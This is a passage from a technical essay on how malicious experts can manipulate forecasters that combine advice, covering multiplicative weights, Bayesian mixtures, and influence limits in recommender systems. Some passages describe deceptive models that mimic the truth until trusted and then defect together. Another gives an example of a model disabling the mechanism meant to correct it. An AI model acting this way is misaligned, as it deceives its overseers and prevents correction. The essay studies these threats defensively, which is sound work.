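The proof again tracks the total weight, but it replaces Hoeffding's inequality with $\beta^\ell \le 1-(1-\beta)\ell$, which holds for losses $\ell$ between 0 and 1. Unlike the previous bound, the resulting bound does not depend on the number of rounds, but it has a multiplier on the honest expert's loss.

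| Penalty factor $\beta$ | Multiplier of $L^*$ | Multiplier of $\ln(1/w)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.39 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 1.005 | 100 |

A harsh penalty removes bad experts quickly but takes too much weight from the honest expert for its occasional mistakes. A mild penalty leaves bad experts with influence for longer. Freund and Schapire show that no algorithm whose guarantee covers any number of experts can improve both multipliers at once.

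If the honest expert never errs, $L^*$ is zero and the forecaster's total loss is bounded by a constant, as in the Halving Algorithm. If the honest expert is wrong in 10% of rounds and $\beta = 0.5$, the bound allows the forecaster a long-run loss rate of about 13.9%. An adversary might be able to cause the extra 3.9 percentage points of loss.

A forecaster that knows $L^*$ in advance can choose its penalty based on that value. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that its regret is then at most $\sqrt{2L^*\ln N} + \ln N$. If there are 1,000 experts and the best one makes 1,000 mistakes, the bound is about 124.

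### A game with one honest and one malicious expert

A bound only gives a level that harm cannot exceed. Etesami et al. and Bayraktar et al. study how much harm a malicious expert can actually achieve against multiplicative weights.

The game has two experts and yes-or-no outcomes. The honest expert is right with probability $\mu$ in each round, independently of earlier rounds. The malicious expert knows $\mu$ and the true outcome, and either tells the truth or lies. Each expert starts with half the weight. The forecaster announces the weighted average of the two answers, suffers absolute loss, and multiplies the weight of any expert that was wrong by $\beta$.

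If the malicious expert currently has weight $\rho$, four things can happen:

| Malicious expert | Honest expert | Forecaster's loss | Malicious expert's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | Right | $\rho$ | Falls |
| Lies | Wrong | 1 | Stays the same |
| Tells the truth | Right | 0 | Stays the same |
| Tells the truth | Wrong | $1-\rho$ | Rises |

Weights change only when the experts disagree, so the adversary keeps its weight if it lies when the honest expert is also wrong. But it must choose its answer before seeing the honest expert's. Without the adversary, the forecaster would follow the honest expert and lose $1-\mu$ per round on average, so any loss above that rate is net damage.

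An adversary that wanted only to maximise the forecaster's immediate loss would always lie. The forecaster's expected loss is $1-\mu+\mu\rho$ when the adversary lies and $(1-\mu)(1-\rho)$ when it answers truthfully. With $\mu = 0.9$ and equal weights, these are 0.55 and 0.05. Etesami and colleagues report that earlier work found constant lying to be optimal when the forecaster's loss is logarithmic. Absolute loss is harder to analyse because the gain from a lie does not always outweigh the loss of credibility.

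### Lies fixed in advance

Etesami and colleagues prove that an offline adversary's best list of lies and truths over $T$ rounds makes the forecaster lose $(1-\mu)T$ plus a term of order $\sqrt{T\ln T}$. The long-run loss rate is therefore $1-\mu$, the honest expert's own error rate, which the adversary can also achieve by lying every round.

They conclude that multiplicative weights is "not very robust", since a naive liar does nearly as well as the best planner. But almost all of the loss they count comes from the honest expert's mistakes. Their formula for constant lying also gives the loss that the liar adds. With $\beta = 0.5$, the liar's weight falls from 1/2 to 1/3, 1/5, 1/9 and so on, each time the honest expert is right, and these weights sum to 1.26. Constant lying therefore adds at most 1.26 to the forecaster's total loss, however long the game lasts. In 10,000 rounds with $\mu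 = 0.9$, the forecaster's expected loss is about 1,001 instead of 1,000.

A planner can do a little better by sometimes telling the truth. Etesami and colleagues construct a "ratio policy" for this. For $\mu = 0.9$, it repeats one lie followed by nine true answers through the first half of the game, then lies throughout the second half. On average, nine true answers restore the trust lost from one lie. In short simulated games, this policy came very close to the best offline list and sometimes matched it.

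The gain still grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The honest expert makes mistakes at random, so the adversary's weight drifts toward zero or one. An adversary that cannot change its plan will therefore often lie when its weight is near zero or tell the truth when its weight is near one.

### Lying when trusted

An online adversary avoids this problem because it sees the weights before each move. Bayraktar and colleagues prove that it can keep the forecaster's loss rate strictly above $1-\mu$ with a simple strategy that uses only two levels of weight. At the higher level, the adversary lies until the honest expert is right, which lowers the adversary's weight. It then tells the truth until the honest expert makes a mistake, which returns the adversary's weight to the higher level.

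Suppose $\mu = 0.9$, $\beta = 0.5$, and both experts start with equal weight. The adversary lies while its weight is 1/2. Once it lies in a round where the honest expert is right, the adversary's weight drops to 1/3. It then tells the truth until the honest expert errs, which takes ten rounds on average, and the adversary's weight returns to 1/2.

The successful lie added 1/2 to the forecaster's loss, because half of the weight was on the wrong answer. The true answer that restored the adversary's weight reduced the loss by only 1/3, because the adversary then had a third of the weight. In all other rounds, the two experts agreed, so the adversary made no difference. Each cycle therefore left the forecaster 1/6 worse off.

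A cycle takes about 11.1 rounds on average, so the extra loss is 0.015 per round and the total loss rate is 0.115. In general, if the weight alternates between $\rho$ and the next lower level $\rho'$, the loss rate is

$$1-\mu+\mu(1-\mu)(\rho-\rho').$$

The net damage never stops growing. After 10,000 rounds it is about 150, and after a million rounds about 15,000.

With log loss, the adversary's harm and help would cancel exactly, but under Hedge it regains its influence by helping when its help has less effect.

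### The limit on what an adaptive adversary can do

Bayraktar and colleagues also prove that no adaptive adversary can push the long-run loss rate above $1-\mu^2$. With $\mu = 0.9$, this is 0.19. The table compares it with the other loss rates in the example:

| Quantity, for $\mu = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.5$ | Loss per round |
|---|---|
| Honest expert alone | 0.100 |
| Two-level strategy | 0.115 |
| Classical bound for a fixed penalty factor | 0.139 |
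| Upper bound $1-\mu^2$ | 0.190 |

The classical regret bound is tighter here than $1-\mu^2$, the bound designed for this game. But $1-\mu^2$ holds for every penalty factor, including very harsh ones for which the classical bound is weak.

Counting the steps by which the adversary's weight rises and falls shows that 0.115 is the true long-run maximum in this example. Starting from equal weights with $\beta = 0.5$, the adversary's weight can take only the values …, 1/5, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 4/5, …. A lie that moves the weight down one step adds the higher of the two values to the forecaster's loss, and a truth that moves it back up subtracts the lower one. The adversary's net gain from each such cycle is the difference between the two values, which is at most 1/6.

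The adversary also can't speed up the cycles. If it lies in a fraction $f$ of rounds, its weight falls at an average rate of $\mu f$ per round and rises at a rate of $(1-\mu)(1-f)$. Each cycle needs one fall and one rise, and the two rates balance when $f = 1-\mu$, so the adversary can complete at most $\mu(1-\mu)$, or 0.09, cycles per round. Multiplying by 1/6 gives 0.015. Extra lies beyond this balance only use up the initial weight, which can add no more than 1.26 in total.

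The same calculation gives a loss rate of $1-\mu^2$ when the gap is 1 instead of 1/6, as if a single disagreement could take the adversary from complete trust to none. A very harsh penalty can come close to that, depending on the starting weights.

Etesami and colleagues compute the best strategy for games of finite length by working backwards from the last round. This is practical because the weight depends only on how many more disagreements one expert has won than the other, so the number of possible weights grows slowly. In their simulations, adapting had a larger advantage over following a fixed list in longer games.

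They also simulated four honest experts against one adversary with a fifth of the weight. When all four had the same accuracy, the result was close to that of a game with one honest expert holding their combined weight. The match was worse when their accuracies ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

These results all assume that the adversary knows the outcomes. Etesami and colleagues show that if it has no information about them, and they may follow any pattern, its best strategy is to toss a fair coin each round. Such an expert soon loses its weight to an honest expert that is right 90% of the time.

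### Why "cannot resist" does not contradict the regret theorem

Bayraktar and colleagues write that multiplicative weights "cannot resist the corruption of malicious experts". Their result is compatible with the Hedge bound, which holds for every possible table of predictions. The adversary's strategy works against a forecaster whose penalty factor stays fixed as the game grows longer, and for such a forecaster the regret theorems do not guarantee that the average excess disappears. In the example, they bound the loss rate at 0.139, and the adversary achieves 0.115.

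A lower learning rate reduces the adversary's gain from each cycle, because each disagreement moves the weight by a smaller step. For small $\eta$, the largest gap between neighbouring weights is about $\eta/4$. But the adversary also takes longer to lose its initial weight. If the experts start with equal weights and the adversary always lies, it adds about $\ln 2/\eta$ to the forecaster's total loss.

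Suppose the forecaster expects 10,000 rounds and uses the rate that the Hedge bound recommends for two experts, about 0.024. Each mistake then removes only 2.3% of an expert's weight before rescaling. The adversary can use its initial weight to cause at most about 30 units of loss, and cycling can add about 5. The total of 35, an average of 0.0035 per round, is within the Hedge bound of 59 and far below the 150 that the same adversary could cause when each mistake halves the weight. The patient saboteur of the earlier sections therefore does better against the forecaster with the harsher penalty.

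### Lowering the rate as the game goes on

If the length of the game is unknown, the forecaster can lower the learning rate over time. Bayraktar and colleagues conclude from the textbook theorem on decreasing learning rates that, with a rate of $\sqrt{8\ln 2/t}$, the worst loss rate returns to $1-\mu$ in the long run. For $\mu = 0.9$ and 10,000 rounds, the theorem limits the forecaster's expected loss to about 1,118, whatever the adversary does.

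However, the theorem and the paper's update formula describe different forecasters. In the textbook version, each expert's weight in round $t$ is proportional to $e^{-\eta_t L_i}$, where $L_i$ is its total loss so far, so the current rate $\eta_t$ applies to all past losses. In Bayraktar and colleagues' formula, each loss changes the weight at the rate for its own round, and later rate changes don't affect it. The two methods are identical when the rate is constant. When it falls, the paper's formula gives early rounds much more influence than later ones.

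An adversary can exploit this difference without adapting. Suppose it tells the truth for the first 8,100 rounds and lies for the remaining 1,900. During the honest phase, it builds up a large lead over the other expert while each disagreement still changes the weights a lot. Once it starts lying, the learning rate is so low that the forecaster keeps trusting it almost to the end. The forecaster's expected loss is then roughly 1,850, well above the theorem's limit. In longer games with the same proportions, the loss rate approaches $1-\mu^2$, or 0.19.

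The same plan fails against the textbook forecaster. The adversary leads by about 810 mistakes when it begins to lie and loses that lead after about 900 rounds. The forecaster's total loss is close to 1,000, the same as the honest expert's. The claim that a falling learning rate removes the excess therefore holds for the textbook method, but not for the formula printed in the paper. A forecaster that lowers its learning rate must apply the lower rate to old evidence too, or an early good record becomes very hard to overturn.

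### Limited corruption

*Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice* (2020) assumes that the adversary can interfere only a limited amount. Experts' losses are random, and the best expert leads the others by an average margin $\Delta$ per round. The adversary may falsify the feedback that the forecaster sees, up to a total amount $C$. The paper proves that multiplicative weights with a decreasing learning rate has regret of order $\ln N/\Delta + C$. This bound does not grow with the number of rounds, and the forecaster need not know $C$.

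*On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems* (Ito, 2021) finds a smaller dependence on corruption for Hedge with a decreasing learning rate, with regret of order $\ln N/\Delta + \sqrt{C\ln N/\Delta}$. With 1,000 experts, a margin of 0.1 and corruption of 1,000, this formula gives about 330 and the previous one about 1,070, ignoring constant factors. Both papers prove that their rates are the best possible, and the results are compatible because they count different losses. Ito's adversary changes the losses themselves. If the adversary instead falsifies only the feedback, the forecaster still incurs the true losses, and hidden changes of size $C$ can add that much to its regret.

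Neither result offers much protection against the two-level strategy. To keep regaining its weight, the malicious expert has to be wrong exactly as often as the honest one in the long run, so the honest expert has no margin over it. Treating the malicious expert as a corrupted version of a clearly worse one doesn't help, because the corruption would grow linearly with the length of the game.

### Experts who want influence

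Other research studies experts who misreport to gain weight, with no wish to harm the forecaster. *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (2017) shows that their incentive to misreport depends on the loss function. Under absolute loss, an expert who thinks an event has a 49% chance minimises its expected loss by reporting 0%. If a second expert is certain that the event will happen, the forecaster receives opposite reports, although the experts' true beliefs together clearly favour the event. Under squared loss, the standard algorithm gives experts no reason to misreport.

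*No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) presents algorithms that have vanishing average regret and make honest reporting the best policy for experts who care only about their weight in the next round. On forecasting data from FiveThirtyEight, their regret was similar to that of the classical methods. Experts who plan further ahead are harder to handle. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) extends the definitions to them, and *No-regret incentive-compatible online learning under exact truthfulness with non-myopic experts* (2025) aims for low regret while keeping honesty exactly optimal. *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts* (2023) gives the example of pollsters who report more extreme forecasts than they believe, hoping to climb a public ranking.

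Algorithms that discourage false reports can have weaker regret bounds. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026) combines language models by letting them bet on their answers. If the models do not behave strategically, the method's regret with respect to the best single model is at most $\ln(1/w)$, where $w$ is that model's initial share of the money. The Bayesian mixture has the same bound, and the payouts reproduce Bayes' rule when every model stakes its whole budget. The algorithms of Freeman and colleagues discourage false reports, but they have a weaker bound, which grows with the square root of the number of rounds.

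These incentives work on an expert that values influence for its own sake, but a saboteur values it only for the damage it can do. A truthful scheme encourages the saboteur to report honestly while it builds up weight, as it already does when following the two-level strategy, but gives it no reason to stay honest once it would rather do damage with a lie than keep that weight.

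## Why a cap on total loss does not protect a single decision

An adversary may need to mislead the forecaster only once. Suppose a town uses a Bayesian mixture to forecast its river's level every day for years, and on one of those days it relies on the forecast to decide whether to evacuate. The limit on net damage gives that day no more weight than any other, so an adversary can stay within the limit and still determine whether the town evacuates.

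### One lie after a perfect record

Suppose the honest hypothesis has a prior weight of $2^{-20}$, about one in a million, the adversary has $2^{-10}$, about one in a thousand, and many other hypotheses share the rest. At first, the honest hypothesis and the adversary both give probability 1 to every actual outcome, while the data gradually refute all the others. Then one day the adversary gives probability 1 to something that does not happen.

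When the others have gone, $2^{-10}+2^{-20}$ of the original weight survives, so the mixture has lost just under 10 bits. The adversary now has 1,024 times the weight of the honest hypothesis. On the day of the lie, the forecaster therefore gives the truth a probability of

$$\frac{2^{-20}}{2^{-10}+2^{-20}} = \frac{1}{1025},$$

which costs it just over 10 bits. The adversary's weight drops to zero, and every later forecast is perfect.

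Without the adversary, the honest hypothesis has to outlast the others alone. The mixture incurs a loss of about 20 bits as a result, but none on the day the adversary would have lied.

| Loss in bits | With the adversary | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| While the data refute the other hypotheses | 9.9986 | 19.9986 |
| On the day of the lie | 10.0014 | 0 |
| Afterwards | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 20.0000 | 19.9986 |

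The totals differ by 0.0014 bits, which is the cap on net damage for this prior weight. But half of the loss has moved to a day the adversary chose.

The adversary does help the forecaster in the early rounds. Suppose each early round eliminates half of the remaining weight on the other hypotheses. In round 15, the forecaster then assigns the truth a probability of 97% with the adversary and only 51% without it.

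On the day of the lie, the forecaster still gives a flood one chance in 1,025. A town that minimises its expected cost will evacuate if the flood would cost more than 1,025 times as much as the evacuation. The adversary therefore has to pick a decision where the precaution costs too much, relative to the disaster, for such a small probability to justify it.

### Other ways to spend the same lead

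The adversary has a 10-bit lead over the honest hypothesis and doesn't have to use it all at once. The table shows three ways to use it when the honest hypothesis always assigns probability 1 to the truth.

| Probability the adversary gives the truth | Probability the forecaster gives the truth on successive days |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001, then 1 |
| 1/32 | 0.03, 0.06, 0.52, 0.97, … |
| 1/2 | 0.50 for several days, rising to 0.67 on the tenth, then 0.75, 0.83, … |

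The forecaster's losses add up to 10.0014 bits in every row. One forecast that is nearly certain of something false produces the same total loss as about ten days of forecasting even odds, though the consequences may be very different.

An adversary that only has to change yes-or-no decisions can make its lead last longer. If the forecaster acts on whichever outcome it considers more likely, the adversary only needs to push the probability of the true outcome just below 50%, which means a loss of slightly more than one bit each time. Starting with 1,024 times the honest weight, it can do this ten times before its influence runs out.

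### From log loss to a count of errors

The Halving Algorithm's limit on mistakes extends to forecasts of any given badness, as long as the honest hypothesis is always certain and right. A round in which the forecaster gives the truth a probability of $p$ or less costs at least $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. With a prior weight of $w_g$ on the honest hypothesis, the number of such rounds is at most

$$\frac{\log_2(1/w_g)}{\log_2(1/p)}.$$

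For $p = 1/2$ this is simply $\log_2(1/w_g)$. With $w_g = 2^{-20}$:

| Forecaster's probability for the truth | Loss per round (bits) | Most rounds possible |
|---|---|---|
| 90% or less | at least 0.15 | 131 |
| 50% or less | at least 1 | 20 |
| 1% or less | at least 6.64 | 3 |
| 0.1% or less | at least 9.97 | 2 |
| One in a million or less | at least 19.93 | 1 |

A forecaster that always picks the more likely outcome therefore makes at most 20 mistakes, however long it runs. If it instead picks at random according to its own probabilities, it makes at most 13.9 mistakes on average, by Hutter's limit on the probability given to wrong outcomes.

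These guarantees are strong for a forecaster that makes a million equally important decisions, but weak for one that makes a single important decision, because they allow an error on any date. To rule out even one round at 50% or less, the honest hypothesis would need more than half of the prior weight, and a forecaster that knew which hypothesis deserved that much trust would have little need for the others.

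### When outcomes are partly random

If the outcomes are random, even a forecaster that knows their true probabilities will make mistakes, so the useful comparison is with that forecaster. Solomonoff proved the classic bound for this case. The squared difference between the mixture's probability and the true one, summed over all rounds, is at most $\tfrac12\ln(1/w_g)$ in expectation, where $w_g$ is the prior weight of the true process.

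With a weight of $2^{-20}$, the limit is 6.9, so the forecaster's probability can be wrong by 0.5 or more in at most 27 rounds on average, and by 0.1 or more in at most 693.

Hutter (2000), in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, points out that this does not settle how many extra mistakes the forecaster makes. Differences that shrink like $1/t$ have a finite sum of squares, but their plain sum is infinite. Hutter's own bound covers the mistakes directly. Let $E$ be the expected number of mistakes by an ideal forecaster that always picks the truly more likely outcome. A forecaster that picks the outcome its mixture considers more likely makes fewer than

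$$H + \sqrt{4EH + H^2}$$

additional mistakes on average, where $H$ is at most $\ln(1/w_g)$. If the ideal forecaster makes 1,000 mistakes and $w_g = 2^{-20}$, there are fewer than 250 extra ones. The ratio of the two totals approaches 1 as $E$ grows, but an allowance of 250 extra mistakes leaves plenty of room for one on a day of the adversary's choosing.

Seeing more data can tighten the bound on a predictor's future error. For Solomonoff's predictor, Hutter gives a bound that depends on how many bits it takes to describe the true process given the data so far. In his example, a sequence endlessly repeats an image that takes about a million bits to describe. The bound on total error allows about a million mistakes, but once the predictor has seen the whole image, the bound on future error allows only a few. That still doesn't protect a decision where one mistake would be disastrous, and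 Hutter knows of no similar bound for mixtures in general.

### When some decisions matter more than others

Hutter gives the example of a betting game in which a dealer uses a hidden rule to choose which of two dice to throw each round. One die has four black faces and two white, and the other has four white and two black. The player stakes \$3 on a colour and receives \$5 for a correct guess. A player who knew the rule would be right two-thirds of the time and earn about 33 cents a round. Because the stake is the same every round, a limit on extra mistakes also limits the money lost. If the true rule has a prior weight of $2^{-20}$, Hutter's formula guarantees a player who uses the mixture an expected profit after about 4,600 rounds.

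If the stake in one round rises to \$30,000 and the payout to \$50,000, an adversary that makes the player back the wrong colour in that round lowers the player's expected winnings by \$16,667. That is as much as the ideal player earns in 50,000 ordinary rounds, but the adversary has added at most one mistake to the count.

Suppose a wrong decision in round $t$ causes harm $s_t$, the stake of that round. If the forecaster can make at most 20 mistakes, the total harm is at most the sum of the 20 largest stakes. With 10,000 rounds of stake 1, that limit is 20 out of 10,000, or 0.2%. Adding one round of stake 10,000 raises it to 10,019 out of 20,000, just over half the total. As that one stake grows, the limit approaches 100% and the bound rules out almost nothing. Multiplying log loss by the stakes has the same effect, because the limit becomes the largest stake times $\log_2(1/w_g)$.

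A cleverer rule for combining experts would not help. *Online Learning in Case of Unbounded Losses Using the Follow Perturbed Leader* (V'yugin, 2010) studies forecasters that choose at random, with any probabilities, which of two experts to follow. It measures the size of a game by its "volume", the sum over all rounds of the largest loss any expert suffers in each round. Suppose that in every round the expert the forecaster is more likely to follow loses 40 times the volume so far, and the other loses nothing. The forecaster's expected loss in that round is at least 20 times the earlier volume. The better expert's total loss is at most the earlier volume, so regret is at least 19/41, or 46%, of the new volume. Tossing a fair coin every round would keep expected regret to at most half of the volume, so no learning rule can do much better than that in this game.

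V'yugin also proves that learning works again if each round's share of the volume shrinks towards zero. When no loss is negative and no round exceeds 0.1% of the running volume, the formula for two experts limits regret to about 12% of the volume. When single rounds can reach 10%, the limit is more than 100%, which makes it uninformative. The earlier *Prediction with Expert Advice in Games with Unbounded One-Step Gains* (2008) notes that algorithms that do well when each round's gains and losses are bounded can have an arbitrarily negative expected total gain in some games without that restriction.

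### What the adversary needs

For an attack on one decision to succeed, four things have to be true:

- The adversary's record looks as good as the honest hypothesis's record.
- The adversary can tell which step is the important one.
- It has enough weight relative to the honest hypothesis when that step comes.
- The harm is irreversible, or too large for later good forecasts to make up.

An adversary can easily keep a perfect record if it can work out what the honest hypothesis would predict. A commenter on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a post about a system that learns to imitate a person, describes deceptive models that mimic the true model perfectly until they hold nearly all the weight, and then all defect at once.

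An adversary that copies accurate forecasts imperfectly is easier to catch. If the true probability is always 80% and the adversary says 78%, it loses about 0.0017 bits per round on average, so a lead of 10 bits lasts about 5,800 rounds. A longer record filters out more of these imperfect copies, but the important decision may come before the record is long enough.

Timing is harder for the adversary. One falsehood stated with certainty uses up its whole lead, so it has to choose the right day on the first attempt. If only one in a hundred days that look pivotal really is, the attack has a 1% chance of hitting it. A group of adversaries cannot solve this by covering every day between them. If the adversary's weight of $2^{-10}$ is split equally among 1,024 adversaries, each lying on a different day, then on the first of those days the other 1,023 tell the truth, and the forecaster gives the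 falsehood a probability of only 1/1025. Halfway through those days, the probability is still only 0.2%. To do serious damage, adversaries holding much of the adversarial weight have to lie on the same day. Another participant in the same discussion expects treacherous models to err at similar times, because they have much more to gain at some moments than at others.

An adversary that lies at a preset step starts with less prior weight than an honest expert, because its program must also specify that step. Hutter shows that after a long run of ones, Solomonoff's predictor gives a zero at step $n$ a probability of roughly $2^{-K(n)}$, where $K(n)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints $n$. This probability is higher for numbers with short descriptions, such as $2^{20}$, which Hutter calls magic numbers. A typical number around a million needs about 20 bits or more. The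 hypothesis "copy the truth until step $n$, then lie" therefore usually starts with about a millionth of the honest hypothesis's weight or less, and its lie hardly changes the forecast.

A more capable adversary could recognise the important step from the data instead of using a timer. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* describes a version in which a civilisation in another computable universe simulates important decision makers. It intervenes right after important decisions, so that a predictor unsure whether it is in such a simulation has to take the interventions into account. The post's author still has many reservations about whether the argument works, but the argument does show how a hypothesis might target important decisions without a list of dates.

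How far an adversary can distort a single decision depends mostly on its weight relative to the honest hypothesis. If it has $r$ times the honest hypothesis's weight and assigns probability 1 to a falsehood, the forecaster gives the truth a probability of only $1/(1+r)$. The falsehood gets about 99.9% at $r = 1000$ and about 0.1% at $r = 1/1000$. More data does not change $r$ while the two hypotheses make the same predictions. An adversary that is the honest hypothesis plus a switch has a longer description, which puts $r$ below 1, so a dangerous adversary needs a shorter way to produce the same accurate predictions. In the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a critic of the proposed safeguard thinks the whole approach fails if this ratio is large enough.

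*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) bounds the risk of harm using the tendency of the true theory's posterior weight to rise with data. If the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the true theory comes to dominate the others. In that setting, a theory cannot predict well for years and then change, because it describes every draw in the same way. But it can still be wrong about one rare kind of case, and it loses very little weight until such a case occurs.

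### Harm that later rounds cannot repair

If the town can recover from a bad forecast, the cap works well. The adversary loses all its weight after the lie, and the forecaster makes no further mistakes. The argument against relying on the cap applies only if a bad forecast causes harm that later good forecasts cannot make up for.

Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, observe that nearly all theory of sequential decisions assumes that errors are recoverable, often by bounding rewards. They drop that assumption. In their model, an agent sees a situation each round and either abstains, for a reward of zero, or acts, for a reward that is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. The reward from acting may fall steadily as situations become less familiar. If extremely unfamiliar situations are common enough, an agent that always acts in the first round can have infinite expected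 regret from that round alone.

An agent with a low average loss can also be almost certain to suffer a catastrophe. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, define the payoff in each round as the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round. The chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round is then the product of the payoffs, whereas ordinary regret compares sums. An agent that runs a 0.1% risk in each of 10,000 rounds averages only 0.001 less per round than a perfectly safe one, yet its chance of survival is about one in 22,000.

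Plaut and colleagues define regret as the difference between the logarithms of the mentor's and the agent's chances of survival. Even a constant limit on total regret is too weak by this measure, since a limit of 20 bits would allow the agent's chance of survival to be about a millionth of its mentor's. They therefore ask for total regret that shrinks towards zero as the game gets longer, whereas the usual goal is only for average regret to do so.

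Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks the evidence so far is consistent with neural networks obtaining something like a regret bound in practice. He sees a harder problem where even a few errors are unacceptable. In his example, a model fails by choosing that moment to dismantle the mechanism meant to correct its failures. This is only one error under a regret bound, but the bound depends on the model being updated afterward, and this error prevents the update.

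### "If you trust the prior, you should not worry"

A Bayesian can object to the example's treating the adversary's forecast as a lie. If the prior weights are the forecaster's real beliefs, then on the day the two hypotheses disagree, the forecaster assigns probability 1,024/1,025 to the adversary's forecast being right. Judged by those beliefs, no other forecasting method has a lower expected log loss, and decisions based on the beliefs also minimise expected harm, whatever the stakes.

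The reasoning is valid, and it shows that the worry comes from outside the model. Anyone who calls the adversary dangerous thinks it deserves less trust than its prior weight gives it. Hutter derives the mixture as the forecaster's belief by assuming that the prior weights are already beliefs. Many forecasters instead get their weights from a formula, such as one that favours short programs, and a formula can give a hypothesis more weight than anyone would on reflection.

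Commenters on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* disagree on this point. One argues that if malign hypotheses had far more weight than the true one, people would probably be living in a malign simulation, and a faulty predictor would be a minor problem by comparison. The reply is that this argument only works if the prior someone writes down very closely matches what that person believes. The simplest program that predicts well may work by reasoning about which parts of reality matter, but that is not evidence that reality itself works that way. The first commenter later marked the simulation argument as mistaken.

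Forecasters can check a prior against the data to some extent. *Martingale Tests for Model Misspecification in Bayesian Sequence Prediction* (2026) warns that even universal Bayesian predictors can be badly calibrated on limited data or rest on wrong assumptions about structure, and proposes tests that run alongside them. Such a test can work like a gambler who bets against the forecaster at the forecaster's own odds and raises the alarm after winning too much. In the example, a gambler who started betting after the other hypotheses were gone would win nothing until the day the adversary lied. The gambler's money could then grow 1,025-fold, but the town would already have acted on the forecast.

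### Weighting losses by their stakes

Another proposal is to update the weights more strongly in important rounds. A mistake in a round with stake 1,000 would then reduce a hypothesis's weight as much as 1,000 similar mistakes in ordinary rounds.

In the example, the heavier penalty changes nothing before the lie. The adversary and the honest hypothesis have both predicted perfectly, so their losses are zero under any weighting, and the adversary still has 1,024 times the weight on the important day. The penalty takes effect after the outcome, when ordinary Bayesian updating would have removed the adversary anyway.

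Stake weighting is more useful against a hypothesis that has already predicted badly in earlier high-stakes rounds, but it slows learning in ordinary rounds. To keep a guarantee like the Bayesian one, the forecaster has to scale the learning rate so that only the round with the largest stake gets a full Bayesian update. If that stake is 1,000 and ordinary rounds have a stake of 1, a hypothesis that assigns 50% probability to the true outcome in every ordinary round takes 1,000 rounds to lose as much weight as it would lose in one full Bayesian update. The guarantee is still only the largest stake times $\log_2(1/w_g)$.

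On the day of the lie, the forecaster has one useful piece of evidence before the outcome, which is that two hypotheses with perfect records make opposite forecasts. Averaging them with weights of 1,024 to 1 almost completely hides the disagreement, but a forecaster that looked at the separate forecasts could see it in time to hold back or ask someone.

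## Limiting each participant's influence directly

Regret combines the loss from following bad experts with the loss from ignoring good ones while the forecaster learns who they are. A designer who mainly fears sabotage can treat the two separately, limit the harm each participant can do, and accept whatever accuracy that allows. Resnick and Sami do this in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* for websites that use people's ratings to recommend books, films or news stories. They prioritize limiting harm because an attacker who can do little damage has little reason to attack.

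Such sites attract attackers. People could buy high ratings on the news site Digg through a side market. An attacker can also open many accounts under false identities, known as sybils. Yan and Van Roy (2009), in *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, found that nearest-neighbour algorithms, which many commercial systems use, can be highly susceptible to manipulation.

### The Influence Limiter

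In Resnick and Sami's Influence Limiter, the experts are raters, and the forecast is of how one user, the target, will rate an item. Ratings arrive one at a time, and each can change the forecast. Once the target has rated the item, the system calculates how much each earlier rating reduced or increased the forecast's error. A rater's contribution is the total error it removed minus the total it added.

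Before the next item, the system limits each rater's influence so that the most harm it could do there is

$$\text{its contribution so far} + \frac{c}{n}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of false identities the designer wants to withstand, and $c$ is the total damage the designer will tolerate. A rater's contribution can never fall below $-c/n$, so an attacker with $n$ accounts can do net damage of at most $n \times c/n = c$, summed over all items. Resnick and Sami call such a system $(n, c)$-robust. The guarantee requires some mild technical assumptions about the attack, but none about how many raters are honest.

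### A rater who helps five times and then attacks

Suppose a good item counts as 1 and a bad item as 0, and the error is the distance between the forecast and the truth. The designer chooses $c = 1$ and $n = 10$, so a new rater has an allowance of 0.1. The designer can enforce this limit by moving the forecast only a tenth of the way towards the rater's own. No error can exceed 1, so this move adds at most 0.1 to the error.

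The first five items are good. The other raters leave the forecast at 0.5 each time, and the new rater correctly says 1. The sixth item is bad, and the other raters have correctly brought the forecast to 0, but the new rater says 1 again.

| Item | Forecast before | Forecast after | Change in error | Allowance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.550 | −0.050 | 0.150 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.575 | −0.075 | 0.225 |
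| 3 | 0.5 | 0.613 | −0.113 | 0.338 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.669 | −0.169 | 0.506 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.753 | −0.253 | 0.759 |
| 6 (attack) | 0 | 0.759 | +0.759 | 0 |

The rater removed 0.659 of error and added 0.759, so its net damage is 0.1, which is $c/n$. Its allowance is now zero, so the rater can never move a forecast again. A rater that attacked on its first item would also have done net damage of 0.1. Waiting doesn't increase the net damage, but it lets the rater do much more harm to one item.

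### What the limit costs

Genuine newcomers start with the same small allowance. In the example, each correct rating multiplies the allowance by 1.5 until it reaches 1, which gives the rater full influence. The table shows how much this limits a rater who is always right, with $c = 1$.

| False identities to withstand | Correct ratings needed for full influence | Error left uncorrected in the meantime |
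|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 18 | 7.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 35 | 16.0 |

Multiplying the number of false identities by a thousand adds about 17 ratings to the wait. Resnick and Sami prove that the Influence Limiter discards information of order at most $\log(n/c)$ from each genuine rater. The Bayesian mixture has a similar tradeoff. If every rater has a prior weight of $c/n$, an adversary can add only about $c/n$ to the forecaster's loss, but the forecaster's loss may exceed an honest rater's by $\ln(n/c)$.

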